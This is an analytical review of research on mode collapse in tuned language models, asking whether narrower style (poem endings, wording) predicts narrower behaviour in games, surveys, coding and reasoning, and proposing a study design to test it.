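Tuning could narrow both a model's style and its behaviour without making one a good proxy for the other. Suppose that three base models use 18, 20 and 22 types of poem ending, and 9, 12 and 9 methods of solving a set of problems. Their tuned versions use 4, 6 and 8 types of ending, and 2, 5 and 2 methods. The correlation between endings and methods is 0.90 across all six models, but zero within either group. We could use the number of endings to identify which models had been tuned, which we probably knew already, but not to predict which of two tuned models had more methods.

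If style and behaviour always narrow at the same time, style can be a good proxy for behaviour, and measuring it can save work, but it can't give advance warning.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closest to testing style and behaviour on the same models. West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

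They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, until they had 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and on a standard statistical measure their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin. This resembles the sharpening described earlier, in which tuning turns a mild existing preference into a dominant one.

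When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models usually avoided repeating any, which made each list look varied. A random sequence of this kind typically has about three repeats, as the base model's did. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tulu models spread their numbers more evenly overall than the base model but were less random, because each number depended too much on the ones before it.

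Next, the models played rock paper scissors and a hiding game with seven places to hide. Their opponent could see each model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move, so a predictable player would lose. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
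| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

Before rounding, the five models rank in almost the same order in both games, with only the last two Tulu versions swapped. If the two rankings were independent, orders this close would occur about 4% of the time. But the games are very similar tasks, and five related models are far too few to establish a proxy. Even between such similar tasks, the effect of SFT differed, with a drop of only 6 points in one game and 45 in the other. The orders also agree less at 8 billion parameters, where the rank correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.9.

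People compared four-line poems by the base model, the full Tulu model and Llama-Instruct, all at the larger size. Each of four topics had separate contests for the most original, most pleasant and preferred poem. The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. The tuned models won three of the four for preference. Across the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

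In one contest, a base model's winning poem about coffee ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The full Tulu model's poem ended with a conventional image of an ending, "Lifting fog, till the day's end". This is a single example, and West and Potts didn't analyse last lines.

A common cause could explain the results, because the models share a base and the tuned versions did worse on nearly everything, but the results don't test whether a narrower style indicates narrower behaviour. Each contest picks the most original single poem, which is weak evidence of how varied a model's poems are. The poetry test also included only three models, and two of them tied on originality with no wins.

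### Colours and concepts

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a model can imitate a population whose members think differently from one another. They used five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had been through preference tuning and the other had not, or had been through one round fewer.

In one task, 150 simulated people each named a colour twice for 199 words, such as "tomato" or "optimism". The researchers compared how much each person's two answers differed with how much answers differed between people:

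$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{|\Delta_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here Δ is the perceived distance between two colours and *n* is the number of people. A higher *d* is supposed to mean that people hold different views and aren't just answering at random. Humans averaged 15.82, higher than any model. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5, which is statistically significant but only about 3% of the human average.

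As printed, the formula can also fail to distinguish disagreement between people from random variation in each person's answers. Suppose half of one population always answers red and the other half always answers green, while everyone in a second population picks red or green at random each time. Both populations get the same score, because taking the absolute value for each person turns random variation into apparent disagreement. Averaging the internal distances before subtracting would avoid this.

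In the other task, people and models answered questions like whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that a population held more than one conception of a word. For humans, this was 0.69 for politicians and 0.43 for animals. Most models had lower probabilities, and preference tuning reduced them by a further 0.08 on average. The two Gemma models were exceptions. The models also failed to reproduce the human pattern of disagreeing more about politicians than about animals.

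Results from Murthy and colleagues suggest that preference tuning narrows more than prose style, although the effects are modest. Most of their evidence comes from models tuned on preferences supplied by AI. The only pair that included a model tuned on human preferences was Llama 2 and its chat version, and they dropped the untuned Llama from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers.

### The same ideas from different models

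A shared cause becomes more plausible if models from different developers narrow towards the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same request. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

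They also pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if every model kept to its own distinct answers and about 22 if the model made no difference, so eight is closer to the figure for distinct models. Similarity scores near 0.71 are also weak evidence that models give the same answers, because Schaeffer's group found about the same score for answers with different ideas.

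The models' answers do concentrate on particular ideas. When Schaeffer's group labelled 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since at least Heraclitus, and neither study had a human baseline, so we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people on this request.

Newer models haven't obviously become more varied. Schaeffer's group tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a November follow-up, cites Patel and colleagues, who found that different models' answers became more similar to each other between 2023 and 2026.

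One result from Jiang's group suggests how a single step in training could narrow both style and content, though they leave the cause open. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with reward models' scores. The two agreed less well among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, tuning will favour that answer, whether it differs in wording or in idea.

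This result is weaker than it looks because keeping only answers with similar ratings leaves less variation for a reward model to predict. The correlation would tend to fall even if the reward model were equally accurate throughout. A better test would check whether the reward model consistently gives higher scores to particular styles or ideas among answers that people like equally.

Embedding similarity also combines wording and ideas in one number, so a high score can't show whether the two narrowed together. The follow-up examines several dimensions of similarity, including vocabulary and style, across models and stages of tuning. But these are all features of texts, so they don't include behaviour like moves in a game.

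Stories have the same problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A language model labelled eight attributes of each story, including its location, genre, cultural context and imagery. The average entropy of these labels fell substantially after tuning, and larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. The average can't show whether stories with repetitive imagery also have repetitive locations, but comparing the labels for each attribute could.

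### Opinions in simulated surveys

Survey answers provide a human baseline that most creative tasks lack. Skobelev and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models details about a respondent, such as age, sex and education, and compared the spread of each model's answers with that of real people in the same group. Three of the models were too uniform on all three surveys, and they were worst on the World Values Survey, the only one that covered many countries. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, in which the answers of 15 models varied too little on seven surveys.

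Models with narrow opinions didn't always behave narrowly on other tasks. Qwen3.5-4B was one of the three models whose survey answers were too uniform, but its solutions to programming problems were more varied in structure than people's, so using either task as a proxy for the other would have given the wrong direction.

Some of that variety in programs may be unhelpful. The human programs had all passed their tests, while the model's programs only had to be valid Python, so mistakes could have made the model's programs more varied. The comparison also included no base model, so the surveys show a gap between models and people but not its cause.

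A model can also seem narrow while its opinions still vary. Karouzos and colleagues tested their Olmo 3 checkpoints on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value. The Think assistant lost 78% of the base model's diversity as measured by embeddings, but a separate program trained to detect contradictions found more contradiction than agreement among its answers. Contradictions fell too in the final Instruct assistant. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think's answers reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency, but embeddings alone would not have shown this difference between the two assistants.

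### Does RLVR reduce the range of solutions?

A model can become more accurate on a single attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 20% of its attempts, and a tuned model solves one 95% of the time and the other never. On a single attempt at each problem, the tuned model has the higher average success rate, 47.5% against 20%. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the base model has a 97% chance of solving each one ($1-0.8^{16}$), while the tuned model can solve only the first.

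Karouzos's group cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models trained with RLVR did worse than their base models when both had many attempts. The group also cite work by Dang and colleagues in which SFT similarly improved first attempts at reasoning tasks but not performance over many attempts.

Their own results are less dramatic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Think got 93% right on one attempt and the base model 56%. With sixteen attempts, every model solved at least 94% of the problems, so there was little sign of lost ability. The narrowing appeared when they took the most common of the sixteen answers to each problem, which raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all alike and mostly right already.

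The effect of RLVR also varied widely by task. In the Instruct line, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, compared with an average of 5% across all 15 tasks. In *Narrative Flattening*, RLVR hardly changed how much style varied between stories. That study used a larger Olmo model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how someone monitoring only stories could miss a large change in mathematics.

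In the Think line, RLVR made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks but meaning somewhat more varied on most of them. Anyone relying on a vocabulary-based test would have wrongly concluded that the range of ideas had narrowed.

### Invented publication records

Heuser argues that models' habit of rhyming too much is part of a wider "cultural collapse", in which they produce idealised versions of culture. In a second experiment, which extended the idea from poems to history, Heuser asked 12 models to imagine being an editor at Random House after the publisher had lost its records, and to list the authors it published in a given year along with their race. Heuser used similar prompts to request lists of English-language fiction authors and their gender.

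| Record | Historical share | Share in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| White authors at Random House, 1950–2000 | 90–95% | About 50% |
| Women among fiction authors, 1800–2000 | 40–50% | 90–100% in most models |

The models' lists contained 43,876 authors of known race and 113,869 of known gender, so chance can't explain gaps this large. In some years, the lists had more Black authors than white ones.

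Both results are large errors about the past, but only the gender result is a loss of variety and so resembles mode collapse. If white authors made up 90% to 95% of the historical list, two authors drawn at random from it would belong to the same racial category at least 82% of the time. In the models' lists, they would match about half the time at most, so those lists were more racially varied than the historical one. For gender, the match rate rose from about 50% in the historical list to at least 82% in the models' lists.

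Heuser argues that tuning pushes models towards whatever users find pleasing or proper, which could mean rhyme in a poem and more inclusion in a publisher's list. This could plausibly explain both results, but Heuser compared base and tuned models only for rhyme, not for the publication records. So far, the two experiments are linked mostly by the label they share.

The prompt may also explain part of the result. Two of its three racial categories, "White", "Black" and "Person of Color", were non-white, and asking for each author's race could suggest that the list should be diverse. The models may also have lacked information about who Random House published in 1957. A fairer test would give the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the same partly completed list and compare how they continue it. If the tuned version moved further from the historical shares, as it did with rhyme, Heuser's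 explanation would be much stronger.

### When style and behaviour diverge

Several other results suggest that narrowness is not a single trait. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the diversity of a model's outputs but improved its performance on unfamiliar inputs. In the Olmo stories, conflict and curiosity declined while other emotions stayed fairly stable. Model families also overuse different words, such as "plea" in Gemma's poems, so a stock phrase that indicates a problem in one family may not indicate one in another.

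Even the features of style don't always narrow together. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of what researchers mean by diversity, summarises Guo and colleagues' study of five writing tasks, in which instruction tuning tended to make vocabulary more varied but syntax and meaning less varied. Whether style appears to predict behaviour could therefore depend on which feature of style a researcher measures.

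Uniform behaviour can also be what developers want. A model should give the same answer every time someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. Consistency matters even more for dangerous requests. If a model refuses such a request 99% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it will comply at least once in 100 independent attempts. If tuning makes refusals more consistent and also makes story endings more alike, the first change is an improvement, but the second may be a fault.

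But uniformity helps only when the common answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Think lost 79% of the base model's diversity. For every model, the most common of sixteen answers was less accurate than a single answer, because it was often the misconception.

West and Potts suggest that losing unpredictability could make models safer, since unpredictable strategies are mostly useful in competitive settings, some of which involve deception. But the same loss would be a drawback in a model that bargains for a user. Researchers testing behaviour therefore have to specify how much variety the task calls for before they treat narrowing as a problem.

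### Has anyone measured both?

No study seems to have measured style and behaviour separately across the same checkpoints and correlated the two, although searches for one have been limited. The closest is by Karouzos's group, who measured the diversity of 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including stories, mathematics, code and questions of value. They report that a model with low diversity on one task tends to have low diversity on all of them.

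That is evidence for the proxy claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, most of the checkpoints fall into two groups, like the invented models at the start of this section. The base model and the six versions trained from it directly with reinforcement learning kept most of their diversity on average. Five of the six SFT-trained checkpoints lost more than 60% of the base model's diversity, and only the Instruct line's SFT checkpoint, which lost 38%, falls in between. This split would produce agreement between tasks even if the order of the models within each group changed from task to task. Second, the researchers used the same diversity measures for the stories as for the other tasks, so some of the agreement could come from the measures.

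Evidence that narrower style gives early warning of narrower behaviour is weaker still. Studies that compare the end of SFT with the end of DPO can show which stage narrowed a behaviour, but not when during that stage, which may contain thousands of training steps. If style changed early in DPO and opinions changed late, the final checkpoint would show only that both had changed.

### A study that could test all three claims

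The study should measure style with coded poem endings, using the chance that two poems on different subjects end in the same way. For behaviour, it should use tasks that don't depend on the wording of an answer:

| Behaviour | Measure | Desired variety |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in rock paper scissors | Probability of the likeliest move | One-third for each move |
| Survey opinions | Chance that two answers match | The human match rate |
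| Programming | Number of different methods among correct programs | More is usually better |
| Simple facts | Chance that two answers match | As close to 100% as possible |

The facts act as a control. If style predicts uniformity on facts just as well as on opinions, it may reflect little more than how much tuning a model has had.

To test for a common cause, researchers could train three copies of one SFT checkpoint for the same number of steps, one on preferences about poems, one on preferences about practical questions and one on both. A fourth copy would get no further training, for comparison. If preferences about poems alone made survey answers more uniform, narrowing would have spread from style to behaviour. If each set narrowed only its own kind of task, ordinary tuning could still narrow both, but only because its data covered both. Repeating the runs with different penalties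 for moving away from the starting model would show whether stronger tuning narrows both style and behaviour further.

Testing whether narrower style is a proxy for narrower behaviour needs many more models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 independent training runs, and several checkpoints from one run don't count as independent. The researchers should calculate the correlation among tuned models only, then check whether it predicts behaviour in a model family they left out.

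Noisy measurements would make the link between style and behaviour look weaker than it is. If the style measure has a reliability of 0.6 and the behaviour measure 0.7, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.52 ($0.8\times\sqrt{0.6\times0.7}$). Measuring each model twice with different prompts would let us estimate these reliabilities and correct for the noise.

For early warning, the researchers would save a checkpoint every few dozen steps and measure style, $S_t$, and behaviour, $B_t$, at each one. They could then fit

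$$B_{t+1}=a+bB_t+cS_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where *ε* is the error. If *c* is reliably different from zero, style helps to predict the next change in behaviour beyond what current behaviour already shows. The researchers should fix a threshold for raising an alarm on some runs and test it on others, counting both missed changes and false alarms.

Measuring a model's moves in a game is easier than classifying thousands of last lines, so style would have little practical value as a warning there. It would be more useful for behaviour that is rare, expensive to test or hard to elicit on purpose. But researchers would still need to measure that behaviour in enough training runs to show that the warning works.
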